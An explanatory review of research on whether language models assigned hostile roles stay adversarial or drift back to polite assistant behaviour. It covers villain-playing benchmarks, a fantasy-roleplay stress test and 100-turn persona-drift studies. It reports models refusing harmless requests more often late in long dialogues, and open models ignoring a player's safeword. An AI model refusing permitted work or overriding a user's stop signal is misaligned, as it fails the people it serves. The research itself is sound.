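# Do language models told to act as opponents stay adversarial, or drift back to being helpful assistants?

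## Assigned roles, the assistant default, and what it means to stay adversarial

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that have been further trained to be polite and cooperative. Developers also assign these models roles, some of them hostile, such as a seller who presses the buyer for a high price, the villain of a story, a partisan in a political argument, or a manager who refuses every discount. A model can play such a role convincingly at first and still, fifty messages later, be thanking the other side and looking for a compromise. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens. Interpreting their results requires some idea of what a role consists of in such a system and what counts as giving it up.

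### How a chat model gets a role

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The trained model produces a probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, over the next token given all the earlier ones. It writes by drawing one token from that distribution, appending it and repeating. The training text is full of people who argue, flatter, haggle and threaten, and predicting what they will say next requires some representation of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network at this stage to an author who has to keep track of what each character believes and intends.

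A developer can get a crude assistant from a model trained only to predict text by formatting the input as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training, which is all the training that comes after text prediction, goes further. Developers adjust the model on many such transcripts, reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones, until it reliably writes the lines of a courteous, cooperative helper.

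A model's assistant default is how it behaves when nobody has assigned it a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found something like this default inside the network. They recorded the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to each word) of three models playing hundreds of characters. The main line along which the characters differed ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default was close to the reviewers' end. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to that region.

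An assigned role, which most papers call a persona, is a character, position or job that someone tells the model to take on. It is usually given in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the other party normally does not see. The role description can be very short. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of telling a model that it is now a British nobleman and should answer elegantly. It adds that such prompts work superficially, but consistent behaviour remains hard to guarantee. A role is adversarial when its aim or manner conflicts with the other party's interests or with ordinary politeness.

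After the system prompt comes the conversation. A turn is one message by one party; a round is one message from each. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the arrangement compactly:

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reply in round $t$, $p$ is the system prompt that assigns the role, $h_{t-1}$ is everything both parties wrote in earlier rounds, $u_t$ is the latest message from the other side, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, fixed by training. When $p$ is empty, the same formula describes the assistant default.

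A model's weights do not change during a conversation, and the model has no separate memory of its role between replies. It computes each reply from the whole text, including the prompt and the transcript so far. The prompt stays the same length while the transcript grows, so a hundred-word role description is all of the text before the first message but only about a hundredth of it after ten thousand words of conversation.

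Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the opening description of a character is only a starting point, which the conversation extends or overwrites. They compare a dialogue system to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and just gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. If asked for the final reveal a second time, the player may name a different object. Similarly, the model continues the text as some character that fits the conversation so far might, without committing to one character at the start.

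Their account concerns models before post-training, and they deny that any "true authentic voice" lies underneath the roles. A model can still revert to the assistant, because post-training has made that character far more probable than the others. Marks and colleagues allow that one persona may perform another, as an actor would, so a model in a hostile role might be the Assistant playing a villain. The Assistant would then be present all along and could show through at any time. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account of model behaviour is, and the experiments on long conversations mostly do not depend on which view is right.

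### One model on both sides

Many of these experiments use self-play, in which two or more instances of the same model interact. The instances can oppose each other because each is a separate run of the same weights on its own text. If A sells and B buys, A's replies come from $f_\theta(p_A, h^A, m^B)$ and B's from $f_\theta(p_B, h^B, m^A)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their prompts, $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the earlier transcript as each instance sees it, and $m^A$ and $m^B$ are the latest messages from each. The function is the same, but the prompts and points of view differ. Each instance sees its own messages as the Assistant's, and its partner's messages usually appear in the user role, which in post-training belonged to someone who needed help.

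Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, build their trading agents in this way, though often with different models on the two sides. Each system prompt gives the agent's identity, its objective and how it scores the outcome, which it must not reveal. The two agents exchange only messages. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, set up debates between two instances of one model. They tell one to support a controversial proposition and the other to oppose it, and give each reasons for its side.

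Prompts of this sort change results. In the buy-and-sell game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with a "competitive" persona won 65% of their games at an average price of about 56, while sellers with an "altruistic" persona won 15% at about 44. This is evidence that a line of instruction can set an agent's behaviour, but not of how long the effect lasts.

In self-play, the opposition also comes only from the prompts. Without them, both sides have the same cooperative default because they are copies of one model, unlike two people, who would still differ in temperament if they tired of arguing.

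Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers Claude negotiating for one person against an agent, possibly another Claude, that acts for someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. So, at least on paper, an assistant can be friendly and still bargain.

### Tone, stance and aim

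That instruction depends on the distinction between a role's tone, stance and aim, which matters for nearly every result on adversarial roles. Tone is the role's manner of speaking, such as curt, warm or sneering. Stance is what the role says it believes, for example that a price is fair or a policy disastrous. Aim is the outcome the role acts to bring about. The three can change at different rates, and one can change while the others stay the same.

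In an invented example, two instances of the same model each try to sell a bicycle to a different buyer. Both have the same system prompt, which tells them to be brusque, maintain that the bicycle is worth 100, and not sell for less. By the tenth round, the first seller has become polite. It thanks the buyer for being patient and says it wishes it could do more, but it still refuses 80. The second seller is as rude as it was at the start and calls the buyer a time-waster, but it accepts 60.

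Suppose also that the same model, given the bicycle to sell but no role, is polite from the first message and sells it for about 60. Then the first seller has reverted only in tone, and the second only in aim. If both still insist that the bicycle is worth 100, neither has changed its stance. Anyone who needed a hard bargainer should prefer the first seller. A novelist who needed an unpleasant character might prefer the second, but it no longer opposes the buyer in any way that affects the price.

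These conclusions depend heavily on what we suppose the seller would do without a role. If the model without a role would also have refused 80, the first seller's firmness shows little about its role. If it would have held out for 90, a sale at 60 is some other kind of failure, not reversion. Careful studies therefore include a matched baseline, the same model with the same inputs but no role.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, shows most clearly that tone can be completely separate from aim. A fixed procedure chooses the simulated counterpart's move and price. A language model then words the message in a polite, matter-of-fact or tense tone, as instructed, but cannot change the price. An ordinary role-playing model produces both the tone and the offer in the same text, and a drift in one may or may not come with a drift in the other.

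Anthropic's constitution separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speakers know are not the speaker's own view. By that standard, a model arguing an assigned side is not lying, so what it says in a debate is weak evidence of the views it would express elsewhere. Its stance drifts when what it says in the role changes, for instance when a model assigned to oppose a policy starts granting that the policy is sensible.

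Measures differ in which of the three they capture. Persona fidelity usually means how closely replies fit the assigned role's knowledge, style and traits. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, for example, have an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' replies) rate each line of dialogue for knowledge, style and staying in character. A villain could score well on all of these while helping the hero at every turn. That may not matter much for a Socratic tutor or a sitcom character, but the ratings miss what matters most in an opponent, which is whether it works against the other side.

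### What can become of a role

Persona drift is any change away from the assigned role as an interaction goes on, in whatever direction. Usage varies on this point. Lu and colleagues apply the term to models that had no assigned role and slid away from the Assistant, which fits the definition if one counts the default as the role they began with. For a model with an adversarial role, the possibilities are these:

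- The role holds. After many rounds the seller still speaks, argues and bargains as its prompt requires. This does not rule out every concession. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that their trades are not strictly zero-sum, since a guest who pays extra for a city view may be better off along with the hotel, and a seller whose instructions allow a compromise can make one in character.
- The model never fully adopted the role. Lu and colleagues sort replies into full role-playing, partial role-playing (the model shows some of the role's attributes but still identifies as an AI) and none. Some of the shortfall is intended: Anthropic lets the businesses that deploy Claude give it a custom persona, but not have it abandon its core principles, and it expects Claude to ignore orders to demean users.
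- The role reverts to default, meaning that the drift runs towards what the same model does with no role. The seller becomes helpful, and perhaps starts looking for a price that suits the buyer.
- The agent echoes its partner. Echoing means dropping one's own role and speaking or acting as the other party's. The seller starts to talk like a buyer, and may ask whether the bicycle comes with a guarantee.
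- The role drifts somewhere else. The seller might grow more hostile than its prompt asked, or leave the bicycle behind for a discussion of the nature of commerce. Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, pulled models away from the Assistant and sometimes into bizarre or harmful behaviour, so the assistant default does not attract every conversation.

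A role that was weak from the start is often mistaken for reversion when a study measures only the last round, so the first round has to be measured too. Echoing is also hard to tell from reversion when the partner is polite and accommodating, because a seller that copies such a buyer and a seller that falls back on its training will write much the same sentences. Self-play makes this worse, since both sides share the same assistant default. Echoing is clearest when the partner's job differs sharply from anything an assistant would do unprompted, as when an agent with a room to sell starts asking to book one.

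### Why real opposition matters

Several uses of language models depend on real opposition. A person rehearsing a salary negotiation against a simulated boss learns little if the boss gives way after ten minutes whatever the person says. A company that tests its sales agent against a model playing a difficult customer will overrate the agent if the customer becomes easy to deal with halfway through. In debate, two models argue opposite sides to help a judge or improve the final answer. If one starts to agree, the judge is left with one case and the false impression that it survived attack. These failures are easy to miss because the exchange usually still reaches a normal-looking ending. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that a customer agent that has slipped into the hotel's role still books a room, but on worse terms for one of the parties, and a count of completed bookings would include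 it as a success.

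## How fully models take on hostile roles at the start

When a model playing the boss in a salary rehearsal gives in, it may have drifted from the role, or it may have been too accommodating from its first line. Reminding the model of its role might help if it drifted, but is unlikely to help if it could not play a hard boss to begin with.

### Refusal, softening and full adoption

A model given a hostile role may refuse it, ignore it, play a weakened version or play it in full. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent social roles internally, uses an LLM judge to score role-playing on a four-point scale. If the model identifies itself as an AI and shows nothing of the role, it gets 0 for refusing the question and 1 for trying to answer it. Partial role-playing gets 2 and full role-playing gets 3.

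A model that only partly adopts a role can respond oddly. When Lu and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to act as a judge, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role of a judge". After they steered its internal activations away from the Assistant persona, it claimed to be the gavel.

Like ratings of persona fidelity, the scale can miss a lack of opposition. A dark lord who offers the heroes a truce could still score 3, even though this is a softened portrayal, in which the name and voice are right but the hostility is weak or missing.

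### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that measures how well models play characters of different moral quality. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to annotate CoSER, an existing collection of scenes from novels. Gemini rated how much background each scene gave, from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded scenes rated below 3. Gemini also labelled each scene's emotional tone, chose each character's traits from a fixed list of 77, and placed the character on a four-level moral scale.

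| Level | Type of character | Share of full collection | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons: virtuous, heroic, altruistic | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good: well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists: self-serving, not necessarily malevolent | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains: actively seek to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% | 2.62 |

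Villains are rare in the full collection of 23,191 scenes, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level. Jean Valjean, deciding whether to let an innocent man suffer for his crimes, is a level 1 case. Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king of *Game of Thrones*, facing a hostile crowd, is a level 4 case. The researchers told the model that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and had it continue the story. They used the acting frame to make clear that this was a performance, so that a poor portrayal of a villain would not simply be a refusal to engage with the material.

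The ranking covers 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Three of the 15 appear both with and without a reasoning mode.

LLM judges listed each point at which a character's words, actions or thoughts departed from the profile, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

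$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of all the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the extra room for error in a longer part.

Scores fell at every step down the moral scale. The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, and scores fell only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. Models seem to have trouble as soon as a character puts his own interests first, even if he wishes no one harm. This matters for assigned opponents because a hard bargainer or a strict manager is much more like an egoist than like a villain such as Joffrey.

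Whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character made little difference to the result, and a reasoning mode did not help (villains averaged 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it, across seven models). The 0.59 gap between paragons and villains is modest. One extra point of deduction lowers the score by half a mark, so the gap amounts to about one more minor lapse per character when the parts are equally long. Paragons were not played especially well either, averaging 3.21.

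### What models play in place of a subtle villain

In one test scene, Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the highest-ranked villain player, wrote the encounter as a battle of wits, and the judge deducted 8 points in all. Claude Opus 4.1, in reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match in which the queen insults the king and he shoves her, and the judge deducted 16. Under the scoring formula, GLM's Maeve, with a single lapse of 4, scores 2.6 before the bonus for turns. Claude's Maeve, with lapses of 5 and 3, scores 0.5.

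Claude's Maeve also gave away the location of a key and so lost the 5 points. Her tone was more hostile than the role required, so counting insults would make her seem the fiercer opponent of the two, but she pursued her aim less well.

The villain traits with the highest average penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Yi and colleagues also name manipulation as a central failure. Loud villains were often easier to portray. Francis Begbie, the violent, impulsive brawler of *Trainspotting*, drew a penalty of only 1.29, while the withdrawn, paranoid John Beecham of *The Alienist* drew 3.88.

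I would not lean on the trait figures too heavily, one might say, and the numbers give reason for that caution.

Characters with the trait "loyal" drew penalties of 3.42 to 3.74, depending on moral level, at least as high as the 3.39 to 3.42 for manipulative egoists and villains. Each character also has about six traits but only one set of deductions, so a high penalty for "selfish" may be due to something else in the same profile.

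### Chat ability and villain quality

A model's overall quality as a chatbot does not predict how well it plays a villain. Yi and colleagues compared their villain ranking with Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two models' replies. GLM-4.6 ranked first for villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 in reasoning mode tied for first on Arena but ranked 14th for villains. Across all 18 entries, the correlation between the two scores works out to about 0.04, which is close to zero.

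Qwen3-Max's last place for villains in its reasoning mode may partly reflect weak role-playing in general. In that mode it also scored only 2.83 for paragons, against 3.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty playing villains to safety training, because developers train models to be honest and considerate, which conflicts with playing a dishonest, inconsiderate character. They point to the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training but ranked only between 10th and 16th.

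The alternative explanation that villains are harder to write because models have seen fewer of them does not explain the results well. The scores drop most sharply at egoists, even though egoists are more common than paragons in the collection of novels.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, had five open models play 211 characters, about half of them immoral, from profiles of similar length and detail. Scores differed little between famous and invented characters, or between profiles written as structured lists and as narratives, but every model scored lower on immoral characters. Rewriting moral profiles as immoral ones, with the same personal details, cut Qwen3-235B's score in multi-character scenes from 38.06 to 15.89. Characters who were immoral originally scored 29.66, so the rewriting itself probably caused some of the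 drop.

Their best evidence on training comes from two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. One had learned only from example conversations, while the other had also been through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better-liked one. Without preference training, immoral characters scored 2.44 points lower than moral ones on fidelity to the profile, a difference that was not statistically significant. With it, the gap was 9.66 points, because the immoral characters' score fell from 13.44 to 7.01 while the moral characters' score rose slightly.

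This comparison avoids the problem that different companies' models differ in many ways besides safety training. But it covers only one model family, and preference training teaches general pleasantness as well as safety. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that conflict, manipulation and harm may be harder to portray regardless of training.

*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) reports that when researchers added more villain dialogue to the training data of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, the model's role-playing scores rose and its safety scores fell.

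The judges are another possible source of error. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether LLM judges can identify who is speaking in a dialogue, which seems a minimum requirement for rating role-play, and concluded that they are not yet "human enough" for the job. Yi and colleagues don't name their judges or report checking them against human ratings. A judge could easily mistake a schemer's bait for a lapse, and Maeve's disclosure about the key might have been bait.

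Jun and colleagues had human raters score a sample and found a gap in the same direction, with Mistral-Small's moral characters scoring 3.63 out of 5 and its immoral ones 3.39. When they changed models' word selection to amplify the immoral parts of a profile, the LLM judge's fidelity scores for immoral characters rose, which would be strange if the judge gave higher scores for niceness.

There is much less support for the claim that the most safety-trained models make the worst villains. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 ranked below every Claude model. From paragons to villains, scores fell by 0.64 to 0.81 points for the Claude models, depending on the model and reasoning mode, and by 0.72 to 0.75 for Grok 4 Fast. The ranking also includes no independent measure of how much safety training each model received. Training probably accounts for some of the weakness, with the OLMo result as the main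 evidence, but how much is unclear.

### A fantasy antagonist under pressure

A newer test shows that models can fail at the same hostile role in opposite ways. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) told three models to play Lord Malachar the Undying, a contemptuous lich-king in a fantasy game. The role had to stay menacing and in character, keep its threats within the genre, and ease off if the player used the safeword "lantern". Simulated players put pressure on these rules in conversations of up to eight turns, and another model judged each reply. The figures below are the percentages of conversations with at least one clear breach.

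| Model | Lost its menace | Broke character | Overrode the player's safety signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 4.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 19.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.0 | 73.0 | 3.8 |

Claude Haiku mostly stepped out of the role, often when players invoked controls outside the game. The two open models, Gemma and Qwen, mostly stayed in it, even when a player asked them to stop. Haiku at least partly failed to stay menacing in 73.0% of conversations, compared with 39.9% for Gemma and 17.0% for Qwen.

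These rates are higher than ordinary players would see, because the method searches for situations that break the role and then tries variations on them. Malachar is a theatrical villain, disdainful and threatening, and models already play that type fairly well. Qwen's consistent menace in that role therefore does not show that it could play Maeve. Only one of the three models, Gemma 4, was released in 2026, and the results may not apply to the much stronger systems released later that year.

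### Weak from the start or weaker over time

Most of these scores cover a whole scene, so they mix the start of a role with what happens later. Jun and colleagues interviewed models with single questions, which left no earlier conversation in which to drift. All five models still scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale when playing immoral characters than when playing moral ones.

The fantasy test also gives results turn by turn. Claude Haiku had clearly broken the rule under test by its first reply in 14% of its conversations, and by its seventh in 38%. More than a third of the violations counted by the seventh reply were therefore present from the start and were not drift. The rest may not be drift either, because the count is cumulative, so it can only rise, and the players kept up the pressure throughout.

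A model's general habits can also soften its portrayal of a hostile role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, against 15.3% of the humans'. A developer who checked only the final message of a simulated complaint might therefore conclude that the customer had calmed down, when the model had been polite from the start.

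A weak start can be mistaken for drift, and it can also hide drift. Suppose a judge rates two sellers' hostility from 0 to 10, and the same model with no role scores 1. One seller drops from 8 to 4, while the other starts and ends at 3. The second seller seems to have reverted further if we look only at the last round, and looks stable if we look only at the change, although it was hardly an opponent at any point.

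## Return to the default over a hundred scripted turns

A model that starts out fully adversarial can still become milder, but a falling score does not show whether it is returning to its default. Suppose a judge rates a sarcastic consultant's rudeness at 6 out of 7 in the opening turns and at 3 after a hundred. The model may be returning to its polite default. But the user may also have moved from complaints to small talk, which would make anyone milder, or the model may write worse as the transcript grows. A matched baseline can distinguish these explanations.

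### The matched baseline

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, reduce the comparison with the baseline to one number, the distance to default:

$$D = |Y_{\text{role}} - Y_{\text{default}}|$$

Here $Y_{\text{role}}$ is the judge's score for a reply given in the role, and $Y_{\text{default}}$ is its score for the same model's reply, with no role, to the same message at the same turn of the same script. If the consultant without a role scores 1.5 throughout, $D$ falls from 4.5 to 1.5 and the role is returning to the default. If the consultant without a role goes from 4 to 1, $D$ stays at 2, so the role is as distinct as it was at the start, although its raw score has halved.

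Researchers have to compare the role with the default at every turn because the default also shifts, as Lu and colleagues found in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. A researcher who measured the default only in the first turn would mistake that shift for a change in the role.

$D$ does not show which of the two runs moved, so the raw scores are still necessary. $D$ also never quite reaches zero. If a role had disappeared completely and both runs scored 2 or 3 at random, $D$ would average 0.5. The two runs are matched only on the user's side. By turn 50 the sarcastic run has 49 sarcastic replies in its history and the baseline has 49 polite ones, which should, if anything, help the sarcastic run stay sarcastic.

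### Eight characters and 102 rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tracked seven models against a matched baseline: small and large versions of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight characters from films and television. The hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the murderous computer HAL 9000 from *2001* and the scheming witch Mary Sibley from *Salem* are villains, and the vampire Lestat is at least a dangerous anti-hero. The other four are Queen Catherine, the manipulative socialite Blair Waldorf, the bumbling manager Michael Scott and the witty teenager Juno MacGuff.

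The system prompt described the character and told the model to speak from its perspective and never admit to being an AI. The model then received one of two scripts, each 102 messages long. In the persona-directed script, an interviewer asked the character about its childhood, values and favourite food. The goal-oriented script consisted of requests that people had made to language models, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The messages were the same for every model and role. With eight characters and a baseline, two scripts and two orderings of the messages, each model produced 36 dialogues. They are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

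Rating the replies in these dialogues goes only so far, since a chat about shortbread gives no evidence on whether Lestat would answer a dangerous question. Holding a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would cost far too much. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore generated each dialogue once, cut it at several points and placed the opening part, or prefix, in front of each test question. For a dialogue of $t$ rounds and $n$ prefixes, the cuts fall at

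$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i \cdot t}{n-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, n-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten prefixes, the model answers every test question after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. The score at each point is the average over a set of test questions $Q$:

$$\mathcal{M}(f_\theta, p, h_k, Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} s\big(f_\theta(p, h_k, x)\big)$$

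The model $f_\theta$ and the prompt $p$ are the same as in the formula for a single reply, $h_k$ is the first $k$ rounds of the dialogue, $x$ is a test question and $s$ is the score for the answer. To find out how the vampire Lestat responds to unsafe requests halfway through his own dialogue, for example, they take its first 56 rounds, add one question from a safety test and record whether the model refuses. They repeat this for the rest of the test, starting from the same 56 rounds each time, so earlier test questions cannot affect later answers.

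The test questions covered personality, knowledge of the character's life, general tasks, precise formatting instructions and safety. A judge model also rated every reply in the original dialogues from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character.

### Fading characters

All three ratings fell over the dialogues, and they fell further in the goal-oriented ones. Unlike a request for a pescatarian dinner, an interviewer's repeated questions about the character's life keep prompting the model to play the character. The difference between the two scripts remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues of equal length in tokens. The larger drop in goal-oriented dialogues matters for assigned opponents because a negotiator or a shop manager spends most of a conversation on practical business.

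The personality test came closest to showing what the characters were drifting towards. The model answered 44 open questions in its role, and the judge scored the answers on the five traits of a standard personality inventory: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. As the dialogues went on, the scores moved away from the character's established profile and towards those of the same model with no role, especially in the goal-oriented script.

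Luz de Araujo and colleagues analysed wording without a judge, using a program that finds words and word combinations typical of one set of texts and not of another. With no dialogue before the question, Gemini playing Gaston favoured "Magnificent" and combinations such as "Gaston" with "fights", while the model without a role favoured "process" with "information", and "As an AI". After longer dialogues, the patterns typical of the characters became rarer and those typical of the default became more common. When the researchers ran the program afresh on replies given after the full dialogue, it found 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50% to 45.73%).

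This figure is a count of the patterns that separate two sets of replies, so it does not mean that the characters were 41% of the way back to the assistant. Nearly three fifths of the original number of patterns were still detectable after 102 rounds. But there is no particular reason to expect a model that was only getting worse at writing to pick up the default's vocabulary, so the result is good evidence that the drift was toward the default.

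In the goal-oriented script, the quality of the models' answers to general questions rose at first and then fell in the later rounds. It also fell for the baseline models, which had no role, so the drop came from the long conversation and not from the role.

### Where the characters went past the default

Refusals followed the same course at first. Before any conversation, models playing a role complied with unsafe requests more often than the baseline did. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave a menacing in-character answer to a question about causing someone pain. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused to answer the same question, in the voice of an ordinary assistant. Across the study, refusals of unsafe requests rose in both scripts until they matched or exceeded the baseline.

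Refusals of harmless requests do not show as clear a return to the default. Models playing a role refused these requests more often than the baseline from the start, and they refused even more often as the persona-directed script went on. The same Gemma model, playing Mary Sibley, at first gave atmospheric advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused to help "even for a fictional TV show". That refusal is out of character, but it is not a return to the default either, because the default model refuses such requests less often.

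Some refusals were in character. After 102 rounds, Gemini, playing Juno, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". With no role, the model described Mickey's Toontown. A count of refusals does not distinguish Juno's reply from Mary Sibley's.

### Villains and the other characters

Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test whether villains fade faster than other characters. Their main results average over all eight characters, and their statistical models treat differences between characters as random variation. Charts of each character's results, averaged over the seven language models, suggest that "villain" is too broad a category for this question.

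The roles differed most clearly in how often they refused unsafe requests. At their lowest, Lestat and Mary Sibley refused only about 40% of them. The lowest rates for Gaston, Michael Scott and Blair Waldorf were between 40% and 60%, while HAL 9000's rate never fell below 70%. Since roles ended at or above the baseline on this measure, Lestat's and Mary Sibley's rates had to rise the most to reach it, and HAL's the least.

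HAL's record has an obvious explanation. A polite computer that refuses things is already close to an AI assistant, so HAL could drift a long way towards the default without any change in his refusals. His description in the prompt includes the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At his peak he refused more than half of the harmless requests as well, and none of the other seven characters reached 40%. Lestat's charm depends on breaking rules, so a return to the default is noticeable at once.

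The prompt told every character to engage thoughtfully with the user's questions and to elaborate where appropriate, so even the villains were not the user's opponents. Some of the character descriptions also include a moral recovery. In Lestat's, he evolves into a "more compassionate and introspective being", so a Lestat who is kind by round 100 may be following his prompt.

### Larger models under fixed scripts

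Larger models kept their characters better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted the seven models into three size classes, with the smaller model of each family in the lowest, the larger in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the highest. They then estimated how the change between the first and last rounds depended on size. With each step up in size, the drop in rated fidelity was about 14 points smaller on a hundred-point scale (confidence interval roughly 5 to 22), and the drop on questions about the character's life was about 18 points smaller (13 to 23). The rise in personality error was also about 5 points smaller.

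The losses remained statistically significant even in the largest models. The open models range only from 4 to 49 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest size class contains only Gemini, whose size Google has not published. The comparison therefore treats any difference between Gemini and the other six models as an effect of size.

The result applies to fixed scripts, where the model's replies can't change the other side's next message. Researchers who let two models talk to each other have found the opposite, with larger models drifting more.

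### A sarcastic consultant and a cold one

Unlike these characters, the two roles Reani and colleagues tested had to be unpleasant to the user, or at least withhold the usual warmth. The sarcastic role was a consultant or coach who had to give sound advice while treating the user's questions as naive, joking about serious matters and trying to annoy. The cold role gave advice like a machine, in formal, procedural lists, without empathy. Both prompts included three sample dialogues.

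In April 2026, the researchers tested these roles, and a baseline with no role, on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3 had written the user's side of the conversations in advance. For each script, it planned the speaker's situation and goals, then wrote 100 messages in order. There were 100 scripts, 25 each for entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Running every script under all three conditions on all three models produced 90,000 replies.

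An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The sarcastic role should raise three of them: harmfulness, inappropriateness, and the negative emotion the reply would provoke. The cold role should lower the other two, empathic language and human-likeness. For each role, $D$ is the average distance over that role's qualities.

For example, GPT-4o-mini's sarcastic replies in turns 1 to 33 scored higher than its default replies by 1.90 for harm, 3.10 for negative emotion and 3.50 for inappropriateness. These differences average 2.83, and the reported early distance is 2.84, so random variation between replies adds almost nothing to the early $D$. In the late turns the distance was 1.12. The gap between the sarcastic consultant and the default assistant had therefore shrunk by $(2.84 - 1.12)/2.84$, or about 61%.

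| Role | Model | Early distance | Late distance | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

Gemini's consultant started as the most abrasive of the three and barely changed. Its sarcasm declined by a statistically detectable amount, but thousands of replies make even a very small change detectable. Sarcasm declined almost identically in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, which come from different companies.

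Model size does not explain this pattern. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, far more than any open model in the character study, but it lost nearly as much of its sarcasm as GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sells as a small, cheap model. The advantage of larger models may hold mostly within a model family, or it may not extend to rude roles.

Reani and colleagues also fitted a straight line to $D$ over the hundred turns. For GPT-4o-mini's sarcasm, the line falls by 2.56 from the first turn to the last. This is more than the 1.72 drop between the early and late averages because those averages cover turns well inside the two ends. If the decline was steady, the two figures agree closely and the gap would have been about 0.7 by turn 100.

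### Which side moved

In the sarcastic runs, the distance between the role and the default shrank almost entirely because the sarcastic consultant became polite. GPT-4o-mini's raw scores in the role fell by an average of 2.59 on the three qualities over the hundred turns, almost exactly as much as the distance did. Its default replies showed no significant trend in harm or inappropriateness.

The cold role gives a more mixed result. Its replies grew warmer and more human-like in all three models, but the distance to default shrank by more than this warming can explain. DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 on both qualities, while its distance fell by 1.15. The average rise was 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 for Gemini, while their distances fell by 0.73 and 0.69. The rest must come from the default replies becoming cooler, provided the cold replies nearly always scored below the default ones.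 That is likely, because the early gaps were more than two and a half points. On this assumption, the change in the default replies accounts for about 30% of the convergence in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and about 40% in Gemini.

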